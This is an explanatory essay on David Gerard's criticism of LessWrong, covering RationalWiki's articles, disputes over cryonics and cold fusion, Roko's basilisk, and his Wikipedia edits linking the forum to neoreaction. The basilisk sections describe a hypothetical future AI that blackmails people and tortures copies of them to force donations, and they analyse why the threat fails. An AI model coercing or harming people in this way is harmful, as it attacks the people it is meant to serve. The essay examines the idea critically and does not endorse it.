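# David Gerard's criticism of LessWrong and AI doom, from RationalWiki to Pivot to AI

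## Gerard at RationalWiki and on LessWrong, 2010 to 2014

David Gerard, born in Perth, Western Australia, in 1967, is a systems administrator and writer who lives in London. He has edited Wikipedia since its early years, was one of its volunteer administrators from 2004 to 2025, and for a time dealt with the British press on its behalf. He is best known for two books attacking cryptocurrency. Since about 2010 he has also criticised LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI, and the main fear discussed there, that AI far more capable than people would probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. His criticism started on RationalWiki, a volunteer wiki that rebuts and mocks pseudoscience, and for most of the first four years he was also a regular on LessWrong.

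### The forum, the institute and the wiki

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson and the self-taught AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky launched in November 2006. According to the history on the EA Forum, Yudkowsky founded the new site in March 2009 with his old posts as its first content. In these essays, known as the Sequences and together longer than *The Lord of the Rings*, he argues that people reason badly in predictable ways, and that a belief is worth having only if it changes what one expects to observe. Two people who argue over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there, for example, expect to observe the same things and disagree only about what a word means. His standard for good reasoning is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The rationalists, the community that formed around these ideas, also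 had more unusual interests, such as cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later medicine will revive them.

The institute behind LessWrong was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a "friendly" AI that could improve itself. He later came to fear that a powerful AI, carelessly designed, could destroy humanity. A program able to redesign itself might become far more capable than its makers, and it would pursue whatever goals they had given it, including mistaken ones, with nobody able to correct it. He therefore thought that getting the goals right had to come first. LessWrong was meant to teach people to think clearly enough to see this, and it also brought the institute recruits and donors.

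Many rationalists joined effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. LessWrong's *Effective altruism* argues that hardly anyone could donate a hundred times more than they do now, but a little research into where the money goes can make a donation do roughly a hundred times more good. Many supporters therefore donate to provide mosquito nets and medicine in poor countries, while others donate to MIRI and similar groups.

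A group of sceptics set up RationalWiki in 2007 in response to Conservapedia, an encyclopedia for Christian conservatives. Its editors start an article from a claim they think is bad, collect references against it and add jokes, whereas LessWrong writers typically start from a question and reason their way to an answer, even an odd one. On the site's page about itself, the editors said they did not aim for neutrality and admitted a slight centre-left bias. Gerard joined a year after the founding, having done similar writing for a website against Scientology that he ran in the 1990s. TracingWoodgrains, an avowed opponent of Gerard, wrote the fullest account of his career, *Reliable Sources*. Several of the quotations below are preserved there, and he chose which ones to include.

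### What RationalWiki praised and what it attacked

Gerard's first RationalWiki article on LessWrong was friendly. As TracingWoodgrains quotes it, the section titled "The good" called most of the site's articles "very interesting" and Yudkowsky smart and "clueful". Under "The bad", it listed "The personality cult of Eliezer Yudkowsky." Gerard became the page's main editor, but other people wrote it too. At least one of them, Tetronian, was also a LessWrong regular, so the early criticism came largely from within the LessWrong community.

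By March 2021 RationalWiki's *LessWrong* had grown long and much harsher, but it kept its praise. It still described the forum at its best as "articulate, innovative, and thoughtful", and credited members with being unusually generous to charity and with changing their minds in response to good arguments, "a rarer phenomenon than one might think". It had softened the cult charge a little, saying that the appearance of a cult had faded but the like-mindedness had not. RationalWiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* was rougher. Its caption for a photograph of him said that it showed his "meat suit" before he uploaded his mind into a quantum computer.

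The main complaint in the longer article is that "the good bits are not original and the original bits are not good." According to the article, LessWrong's explanations of cognitive bias come from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and readers would do better with his own book, but the jargon hides this. LessWrong used "requiredism" for what philosophers call compatibilism, the view that free will and determinism can both be true, and "the fallacy of gray" for the continuum fallacy. RationalWiki said members reinvented existing philosophy because they held it in contempt.

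The article's best example of the original bits is Yudkowsky's treatment of quantum mechanics. His essays defend the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Physicists take that view seriously but have not agreed on it, and RationalWiki objected that Yudkowsky presented it as proven. He did list many-worlds with atheism as a "slam-dunk", in a passage that a LessWrong user later quoted against the forum. In Slate Star Codex's *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, the best-known rationalist blogger after Yudkowsky, answered similar charges from another critic. He called them misrepresentations but allowed that the one about quantum mechanics was potentially the strongest.

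The article's use of evidence about the institute is less careful. GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities by results, assessed the Singularity Institute in 2012 and found that the institute's arguments relied on tiny probabilities of enormous consequences and did not engage with mainstream AI research. RationalWiki summarised this as a finding that donations would work against the institute's own goals. Yet RationalWiki's *Effective altruism* quotes the assessor, Holden Karnofsky, as denying that his objections made a tight case for low or negative value. He thought the institute's arguments were too vague for such a rebuttal. This criticism is serious, but it differs from RationalWiki's summary. The article also notes in brackets that Karnofsky later moved away from his 2012 opinion.

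### Gerard as a participant

Gerard began posting on LessWrong in October 2010 at the urging of Paul Crowley, an old friend and keen rationalist. "LessWrong irritating me seems good for me," he wrote in his introduction. "Or productive, anyway." Over the next few years he posted more than 3,000 comments, by TracingWoodgrains' count, and read all of the site's main section more than once. He had expected the place to be "way weirder than it actually turned out to be". He liked being among so many clever people and was pleased that they rewarded well-phrased criticism.

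He also acted as a go-between for the two sites. In May 2012, in LordSnow's thread *RationalWiki's take on LW*, he assured LessWrong's users that RationalWiki "loves LW really" and told them that if they cared what it thought of them, their real problem was obscurity. He wrote that there was "not much cluefulness bar to being a skeptic" and volunteered that many of the wiki's articles were worthless.

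Gerard's complaints about LessWrong were partly about manners and partly about politics. The site had a slogan, "politics is the mind-killer", from an essay by Yudkowsky, meaning that people stop reasoning once an argument has sides. Gerard thought this rule protected the libertarian assumptions that many members brought with them, because if nobody may discuss politics, those assumptions pass as common sense and anyone who questions them is seen as political. The 2021 article makes the same argument. It is a good argument, because banning a subject does leave people's starting assumptions unchallenged, but it does not show that those assumptions are wrong.

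Gerard also objected to some of the talk about race on LessWrong. A few posters occasionally raised supposed racial differences in IQ, and when someone did so at a meetup, he decided not to attend another. In mid-2013 he complained to another member about "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" there, whose views, he thought, were treated as respectable while any disagreement with them counted as mind-killing. He had also begun to repeatedly bring up Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, and to connect the forum with neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement. By early 2014 he found much of LessWrong "utterly offputting and repellent", although he was still posting there. Even TracingWoodgrains, who is scathing about what came later, describes Gerard's comments from the earlier years as mostly earnest and open.

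### The replies, tested on cryonics and cold fusion

Some rationalists dismissed RationalWiki briefly. One wrote in *What are your thoughts on rational wiki*, another LessWrong discussion, "Rationality is their flag, not their method." The user Vladimir_M argued in more detail in the 2012 thread. He wrote that nearly every RationalWiki article took the position of mainstream academia, or on political subjects that of the respectable centre-left, to be correct, and treated any serious dissenter as a crackpot or an extremist. He granted that this works tolerably well in physics, but argued that where the institutions themselves are biased, the wiki can only repeat their errors.

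Gerard replied that the slant was relative to "a US-based libertarian viewpoint" and asked for examples from the wiki's better articles. Vladimir_M chose the article on pseudoscience, which was among the first links on the front page. He pointed out that it treated peer review as essential to science, although journals had widely required it only since the Second World War, and that it confused peer review with replication, which is essential. The article also left out the possibility that a university department might practise pseudoscience even with peer review in place. Another user, JoshuaZ, thought most of the article was sound and noted that RationalWiki's page on peer review listed serious problems with the system. He also observed that alternative medicine, a favourite target of the wiki, is well regarded by parts of the American left. But he agreed that the article was wrong to say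 that an idea no peer-reviewed journal had published was safely "not science". Important results in mathematics and physics often circulate for years before a journal publishes them. Gerard did not respond to Vladimir_M's example in that thread.

Cryonics is a better test, because Gerard wrote most of RationalWiki's article on it and his argument with Crowley survives with names and dates. In February 2010, eight months before Gerard joined LessWrong, Crowley was collecting scientists' statements about cryonics. In the 1980s, cryonics advocates had threatened legal action if members of the Society for Cryobiology, who study living tissue at low temperatures, kept calling cryonics fraud. Gerard took the threat as a clear sign of pseudoscience, as did the RationalWiki article. In Crowley and Gerard's *comments on Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010), Crowley replied that "Pseudoscientists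 also breathe and wear shoes". He argued that the warning concerned only the word "fraud", which alleges a crime, and that almost any honest business would react the same way.

Crowley was right, because behaviour that is about as likely from an honest firm as from a dishonest one is not evidence of which it is. Gerard gave way and on 16 February cut the inference from the article, leaving only the fact that the threat had occurred. A day earlier, Crowley had thanked him for his work on the article in ciphergoth's *Blog comments and articles* (2010), a post on Crowley's own blog. But Crowley was still unhappy on 17 February, when he complained in a comment beneath the post that the wiki's "snarky point of view" ruled out useful collaboration, and that its writers, when forced to drop one lurid accusation, went straight on to the next with no sense of discovery or shame.

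Besides the bad argument, Gerard had a good one. On LessWrong he said that he would love cryonics to work. But memory appears to depend on the strength of the connections between nerve cells, and he had looked for evidence that freezing preserves it and found none. Advocates could point to micrographs of preserved brain structure, which are encouraging but don't show that the memories survive. This objection doesn't rely on respectable opinion, so Vladimir_M's charge doesn't apply to it. The charge does apply to another of Gerard's remarks, that he and Crowley had agreed after a long talk in a pub that he would not sign up for cryonics unless it became socially normal.

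RationalWiki's picture of LessWrong as overconfident also fits poorly with members' views on cryonics. Yudkowsky could be overbearing about it. In *Normal Cryonics* (2010), he called parents "lousy" if they could afford to sign their children up and didn't. Yet he did not consider cryonics a slam-dunk. *LessWrong and cryonics* analyses the forum's 2012 survey, in which about a sixth of veterans had signed up and no newcomers had, even though the veterans gave cryonics lower odds of success. This suggests that the veterans who signed up were betting on a long shot.

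Yudkowsky's own reply to RationalWiki concerned cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen in a tabletop apparatus near room temperature. A physics student had argued on LessWrong, in *Cold fusion real after all*, that the effect was genuine. Gerard pointed readers to RationalWiki's article, which called cold fusion mainly a scam in its opening lines. Yudkowsky did not believe in cold fusion either, but he objected to the order of the argument. "The right to mock has to be earned, not stolen," he wrote. He thought an honest article would begin with the failure to replicate the experiments, then cover the lack of any theory that would allow them, then what most scientists think, and mention the swindlers only at the end. Swindlers gather around true ideas as well as false ones, as they do when they use the word "quantum" to sell rubbish, so their presence is little evidence about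 the physics. The sentence about scams was removed from the article during the exchange.

This was sound advice, and it would have caught the mistake about lawsuits as well. But the episode also supports RationalWiki's reflex of siding with the mainstream, which had led it to the right answer when a LessWrong author reasoning carefully from the published experiments reached the wrong one. He lowered his estimate after a commenter showed him a failed replication that he had missed.

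### The effective altruism article

In April 2014, towards the end of his time as a LessWrong regular, Gerard created RationalWiki's article on effective altruism. The version that TracingWoodgrains quotes describes the movement's supporters as "well-off libertarians congratulating each other on what wonderful human beings they are", who take harmful jobs, excuse themselves by giving to well-chosen charities, and never question the system that produces the problems. This includes a serious criticism that critics on the left have often made of philanthropy. It applies mostly to "earning to give", the advice to take a highly paid job and donate much of the salary, and doesn't address whether the charities work.

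A few months later, some effective altruists who believed the wiki's statement that it welcomed constructive changes tried to improve the page. One added more of the movement's own perspective, and Gerard reverted the edit. Kelsey Piper, later a journalist at Vox, made another attempt, which a different editor reverted, and neither she nor the first contributor came back.

By March 2021 the article no longer contained Gerard's original phrases about libertarians congratulating each other, and it explained how GiveWell compares charities and why few people really give away all they can. It still mocked supporters' concern for the long-term future, which it described as amounting in practice to "sending money to Eliezer Yudkowsky". It also reproduced a 2014 survey of the movement, with a warning that the respondents were self-selected, in which 211 people reported giving to the Against Malaria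 Foundation and 77 to MIRI.

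## The RationalWiki article on Roko's basilisk and the replies to it

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future AI might punish people for not having helped to create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject for more than five years. For most of that time the fullest public account was a RationalWiki article. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard edited the article hundreds of times starting in early 2013. Gerard wrote in a blog post, *Ineffective altruism* (2023), that most of it was his work.

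### From the post to the end of the ban

Roko was a prolific and respected member of the forum and, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an intern at Yudkowsky's institute. The day before, he had written about donors who felt torn between the institute and the people they loved. In his new post, he wrote that a benevolent AI might have committed itself in advance to punish everyone who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their spare income to reduce it. He added that somebody at the institute had already had nightmares about this.

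Roko's way out was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate the winnings. If the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics is right, some version of the buyer wins, so he reasoned that the buyer would have kept their side of the bargain. A commenter asked whether he was really doing this, and he answered "sure".

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot. He wrote, partly in capitals, that nobody should think about a blackmailing superintelligence in enough detail to give it a motive to carry out the blackmail. He then removed the post and all the comments, saying it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko deleted everything else he had written on the site. He came back briefly in December to say he wished he had never come across any of these ideas.

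Moderators kept removing references to the subject, which led to a protest. In *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (2010), the user waitingforgodel promised to raise the risk of human extinction by 0.0001% every time LessWrong censored a post, by emailing right-wing bloggers in support of a law that waitingforgodel thought would do harm. Yudkowsky did not give in. A few weeks later, another user named the idea after the images in David Langford's story "BLIT", which kill anyone who looks at them.

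RationalWiki's page on LessWrong soon mentioned the affair, and frightened LessWrong readers began to email the wiki's editors because they could not discuss their fears on the forum. The editors say they created the separate article in response to these emails. It includes a long section for worried readers, with arguments against the basilisk and advice to spend time with friends or see a therapist.

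In July 2014 David Auerbach's Slate article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" brought the story to a much larger audience. Yudkowsky replied at length on Reddit the next month, and Gerard joined the argument there. According to TracingWoodgrains, Yudkowsky accused Gerard of a pattern of malicious lying and asked people not to take Gerard's word for anything. In November the webcomic xkcd ran a joke about an AI that would torment everyone who failed to mock "the Roko's Basilisk people", in a caption preserved in explain xkcd's *1450*. LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own account.

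### The premises

RationalWiki's editors rebuilt the argument from ideas already common on LessWrong. It starts with a benevolent superintelligence, like the AI Yudkowsky had once proposed that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. About 150,000 people die every day, so such an AI could save a great many lives by arriving sooner. If it simply adds up benefits and harms, it might accept the torture of a few people to save those lives. Yudkowsky had defended this kind of arithmetic in a well-known essay, where he argued that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than for a large enough number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. His readers therefore had some reason to think that an AI could be both benevolent and cruel.

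The AI might not exist until its targets are dead, so the argument also depends on a view about personal identity. Many LessWrong members think of a mind as a pattern of information, which a computer could run as well as a brain can. Yudkowsky added that an exact copy of you would be you, not just somebody very similar. On this view, an AI could punish the dead by re-creating them. RationalWiki's editors replied that the information needed for an accurate copy no longer exists, and that the threat is meaningless to anyone who rejects this view of identity. But the threat could still matter to such people, because the AI could punish them without copying them if they were still alive, and most people would not want even a stranger to be tortured on their account.

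Another problem is that an AI that does not exist yet cannot threaten anybody in the ordinary way. Roko got round this with ideas from decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed one holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take it alone, or nothing otherwise. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Yet players who take only the closed box usually go home with $1 million, while those who take both usually get $1,000.

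Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which he never fully worked out, the player should take only the closed box. The player's choice and the prediction both depend on how the player reasons, so the player should choose as if deciding both. By the same logic, two agents who could predict each other well enough might make a deal without meeting, which LessWrong calls acausal trade. Roko's AI uses it for blackmail. People foresee that the AI will punish them for not donating, and the AI foresees that this will make them donate.

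The last premise is that the threat works only on people who know about it. Someone who has never heard of it cannot be influenced by it, so punishing that person would achieve nothing. Some of Roko's readers complained that he had put them in danger merely by telling them about it.

### Why the threat fails

Suppose a donation is worth 100 units to the AI because it brings the AI into existence sooner, and punishing someone uses computing power worth 1 unit. The AI's results are then as follows.

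| | AI punishes those who did not donate | AI never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Person donates only under threat | 100 | 0 |
| Person ignores threats | −1 | 0 |

By the time the AI exists, people have either donated or not. Punishing someone loses it 1 unit and cannot change the past, so an AI that considers only the effects of its actions will not do it. LessWrong commenters made this objection at the time. An AI that used timeless decision theory might still punish, because it would also consider how people respond when they predict its behaviour. A threat gains it 100 units if the person gives in and loses it 1 unit if the person ignores it, so the AI has no reason to threaten anyone who reliably ignores threats. Yudkowsky said so in the comment where he shouted at Roko, though he admitted that nobody had yet proved it formally.

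LessWrong users found gaps in this answer when they discussed the comic in FiftyTwo's *xkcd on the AI box experiment* (2014). Jiro asked what would happen if a blackmailer committed to punishing people even when it gained nothing by doing so. This can happen, and waitingforgodel's threat against LessWrong was much like it. Ignoring threats makes them unprofitable, but someone may still carry one out.

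Another user, wedrifid, pointed out that other people's choices matter too. In the example, an AI that could not tell people apart would benefit from threatening everyone if more than about 1% gave in, and would then punish the ones who refused. RationalWiki's editors replied that an AI that cannot predict whether you would refuse does not know you well enough to make a copy that counts as you.

The human would also have to predict the AI, and this is the greatest difficulty for Roko's argument. Nobody in 2010 knew how a future superintelligence would reason. A frightened person would donate whether or not the AI would actually punish anyone, so the AI could gain its 100 units without giving up the 1. In his 2014 reply, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

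There is also no good reason to worry about Roko's AI more than any other. A different one might punish people who gave in to threats, or people who helped to build AI at all. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case there is a hell, has the same problem, since another god might punish people for believing out of fear. Roko had argued in 2010 that even a one-in-a-billion chance would matter with 10^50 future lives at stake, but the same calculation makes the rival AIs matter just as much. He accepted this objection in 2020.

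RationalWiki's editors also listed about a dozen things that must all be true for the basilisk to work. Even if each independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all twelve being true would be about 1 in 4,000. The editors went too far in concluding that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is. Extra details do make a story less probable, but a story can also be convincing because there is good evidence for it. The argument about details came from Yudkowsky's essays, which the editors cited, so they were using LessWrong's own ideas to calm its readers when the site would not do so itself.

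### What LessWrong believed

Accounts of the affair often treat three separate claims as one: that somebody posted the idea on LessWrong, that Yudkowsky treated it as dangerous, and that rationalists believed it. Nobody disputes that Roko posted it. Readers can infer little about the forum from this, because almost any member could post there, although Roko was better known than most.

People dispute what Roko was arguing for. Rob Bensinger, who explained the affair on LessWrong when the ban ended, complained that RationalWiki had got the argument backwards. Its editors had introduced the basilisk as an argument used to make people donate, but gave no example of anyone using it that way. Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that would behave like this. When a commenter told him that threats of torture were more likely to bring an angry mob to the institute's gates than more money,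 Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

Bensinger was right about the conclusion, but his account is slightly oversimplified. Roko warned against building the AI, but he also told donors how to satisfy it by means of the lottery ticket. By March 2021 the RationalWiki article explained that he was partly criticising the institute's plans, but its introduction still presented the basilisk as a reason to support those plans.

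There is strong evidence that Yudkowsky treated the idea as dangerous. In 2010 he wrote that he was banning the post partly to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail. In 2014 he said he had never believed that a benevolent AI would torture people for failing to help it, and put the probability at about zero. But he had feared that some other version of the argument might work. He saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it, so he thought even a small risk justified deleting the post.

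This explanation is consistent with what he wrote in 2010, when he also doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. But readers could easily misread him at the time, because his deletion notice said only that the claims in the post were "hopefully" untrue, and he then prevented anyone from discussing whether they were. The comments he deleted included many of the best counterarguments, so the people who were most frightened could no longer find them. He later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

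The claim that rationalists believed in the basilisk has much less support. Most commenters on Roko's post rejected his argument. After the deletion, a few users who had read it urged people not to look for it, while others found the ban absurd and wanted the post back. A 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong asked whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 79.4% said no, 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 8.8% simply said yes. The respondents were self-selected, and people can be anxious about an idea they think is silly, as RationalWiki's editors noted. The figures suggest that the basilisk upset a minority, but they don't show how many of those people believed in it.

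The anonymous editor who first described the affair on RationalWiki inferred from the ban that LessWrong's members believed the idea. The 2021 article was more careful, stating that neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong endorsed the basilisk, but that some members took it seriously and the forum promoted almost all of the premises. This is mostly fair, but a person can hold those premises and still reject the conclusion. Yudkowsky did so because he thought a good decision theory would also tell people to ignore blackmail.

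Gerard was sometimes less careful elsewhere than in the article. TracingWoodgrains reports that he wrote on a Wikipedia noticeboard that effective altruism "keeps assessing 'give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk'" as an incredibly valuable form of charity. This is wrong, because effective altruists who donate to prevent an AI catastrophe mainly fear an AI that does not care about people, whereas Roko's AI was supposed to care about them a great deal.

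### How the story spread

Many later writers learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki. Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) recommends the wiki as "the definitive source", although the blogger was unsure how seriously LessWrong had taken the idea. The anthropologist Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) cites the Slate article, RationalWiki's copy of the deleted post, and the wiki's page on LessWrong. Elizabeth Sandifer, a friend of Gerard's, used the article in her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*.

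RationalWiki's editors had suggested replacing "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". Singler also treats the basilisk as a kind of religious idea, and The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* compares it to the deal that most religions offer. The similarity to religion is obvious enough that these writers may have noticed it independently of RationalWiki.

Other popular accounts draw more on Auerbach's Slate article and on the ban. Grunge's *Roko's Basilisk* cites Slate for the story of the deletion, and IFLScience introduced the idea as a banned thought experiment. Auerbach argued that some LessWrong members held all the beliefs that would make the basilisk a threat to them, though he did not claim that it was likely to exist. He said he worried less about the basilisk than about people who thought they had risen above conventional morality. Bensinger objected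 that Auerbach never established how many members, if any, were afraid.

The ban probably did more than RationalWiki to make the basilisk famous. According to the wiki's own editors, people often posted silly extrapolations of LessWrong's ideas, and other members voted them down and forgot them. They would probably have done the same with Roko's post if Yudkowsky had left it alone. The timing also supports this. The journalist Nitasha Tiku wrote in July 2012 about rationalists who were reluctant to mention the basilisk, and Google searches for its name were rising by the end of that year, shortly before Gerard began his heavy editing.

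RationalWiki had more influence over what people thought had happened. It kept a copy of the post, and for several years its account had almost no competition, because the people who could have corrected it were not allowed to discuss the subject on their own forum. By November 2014 its article was at the top of Google's results. Gerard had said soon after the affair that the basilisk would be "in every history of the site forever", and his work on the article helped make this true.

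Yudkowsky also kept the story going. When the xkcd comic appeared, he posted a long attack on RationalWiki on Reddit, although the comic had not mentioned the wiki. Moderators removed his comment and later restored an edited version. In FiftyTwo's thread, one LessWrong user complained that Yudkowsky had removed people from a Facebook group after they discussed the Slate article. Yudkowsky answered that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, including those who mocked the basilisk. Several users begged him to be less angry about it, and one suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI.

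## Disputes over Wikipedia's coverage of rationalists, 2014 to 2025

Wikipedia had no article about LessWrong until 2014. Gerard had created a page with that title in 2010, but it only redirected to the article about Yudkowsky. In March 2014 he cautioned LessWrong users who wanted an article, saying that "Having a Wikipedia article is a curse." A few of them wrote a short one anyway. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard went on to edit it more often and write more of its content than anyone else. His edits there, and later to the article on Scott Alexander, led other editors to accuse him of using the encyclopedia against people he disliked.

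### The rules on sources and quarrels

Wikipedia's editors are mostly strangers, so they settle arguments by pointing to published sources. Anyone who adds a statement should be able to cite a reliable source for it, and may not add conclusions that no reliable source has published. A reliable source is roughly a publication with a reputation for checking facts. Articles must also be neutral, which in practice means covering the significant views in proportion to the attention that reliable sources give them. An editor can therefore delete a true statement because no reliable source has published it, or because it gets more space than its coverage in those sources justifies.

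Wikipedia's coverage depends heavily on which publications its editors accept as sources. Editors keep a colour-coded list of them, and have fought over it harder since 2017, when they banned citations to the Daily Mail. Only a dozen or so editors took part in three discussions of the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, and most gave opinions without supporting them, but editors have treated the site as unreliable ever since. Gerard became one of the busiest enforcers of the list. TracingWoodgrains estimates that he made more than 50,000 edits removing disfavoured sources, sometimes changing dozens of articles in a few minutes.

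Under another rule, an editor who has a significant dispute with someone, on or off Wikipedia, or who is their avowed rival, should not edit material about them.

Gerard knew these rules well and had helped to write some of them. In his early years on the site, he was also sceptical of how people used them. He wrote most of an essay on Wikipedia's processes that criticised editors for treating the guideline on reliable sources as "robotic instructions" and using it as a bludgeon. Writing on LessWrong, he said that anyone a newspaper had ever quoted would laugh at the idea that newspapers are reliable. He later took nearly the opposite view, that if no reliable source had covered something, "then the real world didn't care".

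### The basilisk in the LessWrong article

It was another administrator, Sandstein, who added a section on the basilisk to the article in July 2014, just after Slate's piece appeared. Gerard made his first small changes the next day. The section was reasonable under Wikipedia's rules, since a well-known magazine had devoted a whole article to the subject. It was less clear how much of a short entry the basilisk should fill.

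In 2015 Gerard removed a large block of favourable text, commenting that "a Wikipedia article should not read like publicity material". When other editors merged the basilisk into the site's history, he restored its separate section. He also fought to keep a statement implying that LessWrong's taboo on the subject had lasted five years. He lost that dispute, but restored the statement six months later. The formal ban did last that long, but his opponents were right that it had stopped working before it ended, since users had openly discussed the xkcd comic.

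Most of these edits are easy to defend individually. Wikipedia's editors cut promotional writing every day, and they often cut announcements that only the subject has published, as Gerard did in 2018 when a new team took over LessWrong and announced a redesign. But the sourcing rules don't explain his changes to the "see also" list. He deleted it in early 2015 and later tried to restore it with a single link, to RationalWiki, where he was the system administrator.

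The balance of the article affected at least some readers. One LessWrong user remembered looking up the forum on Wikipedia after reading a couple of posts, and concluding that LessWrong was mostly right but strangely fixated on the basilisk. A friend of this user thought everyone on LessWrong was an idiot because of the basilisk, and seemed to know nothing else about the forum. These are only anecdotes, but a newcomer could not tell from the article that the basilisk, which had its own section, was one of thousands of topics the forum had discussed.

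### From RationalWiki to a Wikipedia footnote

Neoreaction began in 2007 with the blog of Curtis Yarvin, a software entrepreneur. He described progressive politics as a virus that leads to chaos and tyranny, and wanted a return to hierarchy and rule by a single authority. In a 2013 article on the movement, TechCrunch mentioned in passing that neoreactionaries sometimes turned up on tech forums such as Hacker News and LessWrong. For a couple of years, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong said little except that the forum had been mentioned in articles about neoreactionaries.

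In May 2016 Gerard advertised a crowdfunding campaign for Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. Sandifer had been his ally on Wikipedia from the early 2000s until 2013, when its arbitrators banned her for revealing details about another editor. Gerard said he had spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity" for the book. Soon afterwards he began expanding the neoreaction material in Wikipedia's LessWrong article. He stopped an editor from deleting it. When the same editor tried to put it in context by listing subjects that LessWrong discussed more often, Gerard demanded reliable sources for those. After Adam Riggio's essay about Sandifer's book came out, Gerard added it to the citations.

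TracingWoodgrains calls the sourcing circular, saying that Gerard supplied his ideas to Sandifer, Riggio wrote about her book, and Gerard cited Riggio. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Sandifer thanks Gerard in the book's acknowledgments for directing her to sources, and a footnote cites his RationalWiki article on the basilisk. But Gerard used Riggio's essay to support a claim about neoreaction, and it is only an inference that Sandifer got that claim from him too. The inference is plausible because he had been rewriting RationalWiki's article on neoreaction since early 2014, and one of his first changes was to bring LessWrong into it. She may also have had other grounds. *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a post on her site Eruditorum Press, appeals to the accounts of "numerous people who were active in the community", although it sends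 readers who want details to a podcast with Gerard.

The post also treats the connection as self-evident and says that proving it was not the point of the book. That makes the Wikipedia citation awkward, because Gerard was supporting a factual claim with an essay about a book that had not set out to establish it.

The next step, from the book to the essay, is partly documented. Nobody disputes that Riggio was writing about Sandifer's book. TracingWoodgrains adds that Gerard and Sandifer "got another friend to review the book", but he gives no evidence that either of them asked Riggio to write it. The last step is recorded in Wikipedia's edit history, which, according to TracingWoodgrains, shows that Gerard added the essay himself. Gerard later replaced a citation about Yudkowsky's hatred of neoreactionaries with the essay, so that he could say in a footnote that Yudkowsky had many neoreactionary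 fans despite finding their racist politics disgusting.

Gerard also cited Breitbart, a right-wing site of a kind he usually distrusted, and the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, both of which linked the origins of neoreaction to LessWrong. TracingWoodgrains suspects that their writers had also relied on Gerard's articles, but he could not confirm this when he asked them. One of the two Breitbart writers could not remember, the other did not reply, and the newspaper said the notes for its article no longer existed.

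An editor called PDVk deleted the neoreaction section in 2019, writing that all its sources came from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article or from RationalWiki. This was an exaggeration, since TechCrunch had published its remark before LessWrong users wrote the Wikipedia article and before Gerard began working on RationalWiki's page on neoreaction. But the remark was only one sentence, and Gerard had filled out the section with an essay about a book he had worked on and two articles whose sources nobody could trace.

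Gerard called PDVk a fringe theorist, asked for help on a Wikipedia noticeboard and demanded proof. The section stayed. Throughout, he defended himself by saying that he followed the published sources, and he had told LessWrong users in 2017 that if those sources led back to him, this only showed he was an expert on the subject. This defence has some merit, because experts do edit Wikipedia and writers on a small subject often consult the same few people. But an expert can still have a stake in a particular book, and Gerard could have proposed the essay on the article's discussion page and left the decision to someone who had not helped to research and publicise the book.

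Gerard was also selective about the evidence. When someone objected in 2016 that neoreaction was unpopular on LessWrong, he added a survey in which fewer than 2% of members identified as neoreactionary. He later questioned the survey's reliability several times, and he deleted it when he gave neoreaction its own section.

### How close LessWrong was to neoreaction

Neoreaction did not grow out of LessWrong. Yarvin started his blog two years before the forum existed. He had occasionally commented on Overcoming Bias, but in his one post about LessWrong he called rationalists humourless servants of power and renamed the site "Less Wrongthink". Eruditorum Press attributes this hostility to "the ardor only an ex-believer can muster", but his few comments on Overcoming Bias are weak evidence that he was ever a believer.

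The more plausible claim is that neoreactionaries were unusually common on LessWrong. Under 2% is only a few people, fewer than 20 in a forum with 1,000 regular members. But hardly anyone in the general population had heard of neoreaction, so even 1% would have been disproportionate, the word Eruditorum Press uses. The same post describes a larger group who did not share these ideas but were happy to take them seriously. A question about what people call themselves cannot measure that group.

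The best-known rationalists were hostile to neoreaction. Yudkowsky wanted people to block neoreactionaries and delete their comments instead of arguing with them. Alexander did argue with them, and wrote what TracingWoodgrains considers the most thorough rebuttal on the internet. Gerard still thought Alexander was too calm and charitable towards neoreactionaries and not charitable enough towards the social justice left. This complaint is about tone and priorities, and it could hold even if Alexander rejected everything neoreactionaries stood for. The length of the rebuttal suggests that Alexander thought his readers might come across these ideas. A LessWrong user made a similar point, arguing that the forum should discuss neoreaction because its supporters wrote in LessWrong's jargon and outsiders would associate the two anyway.

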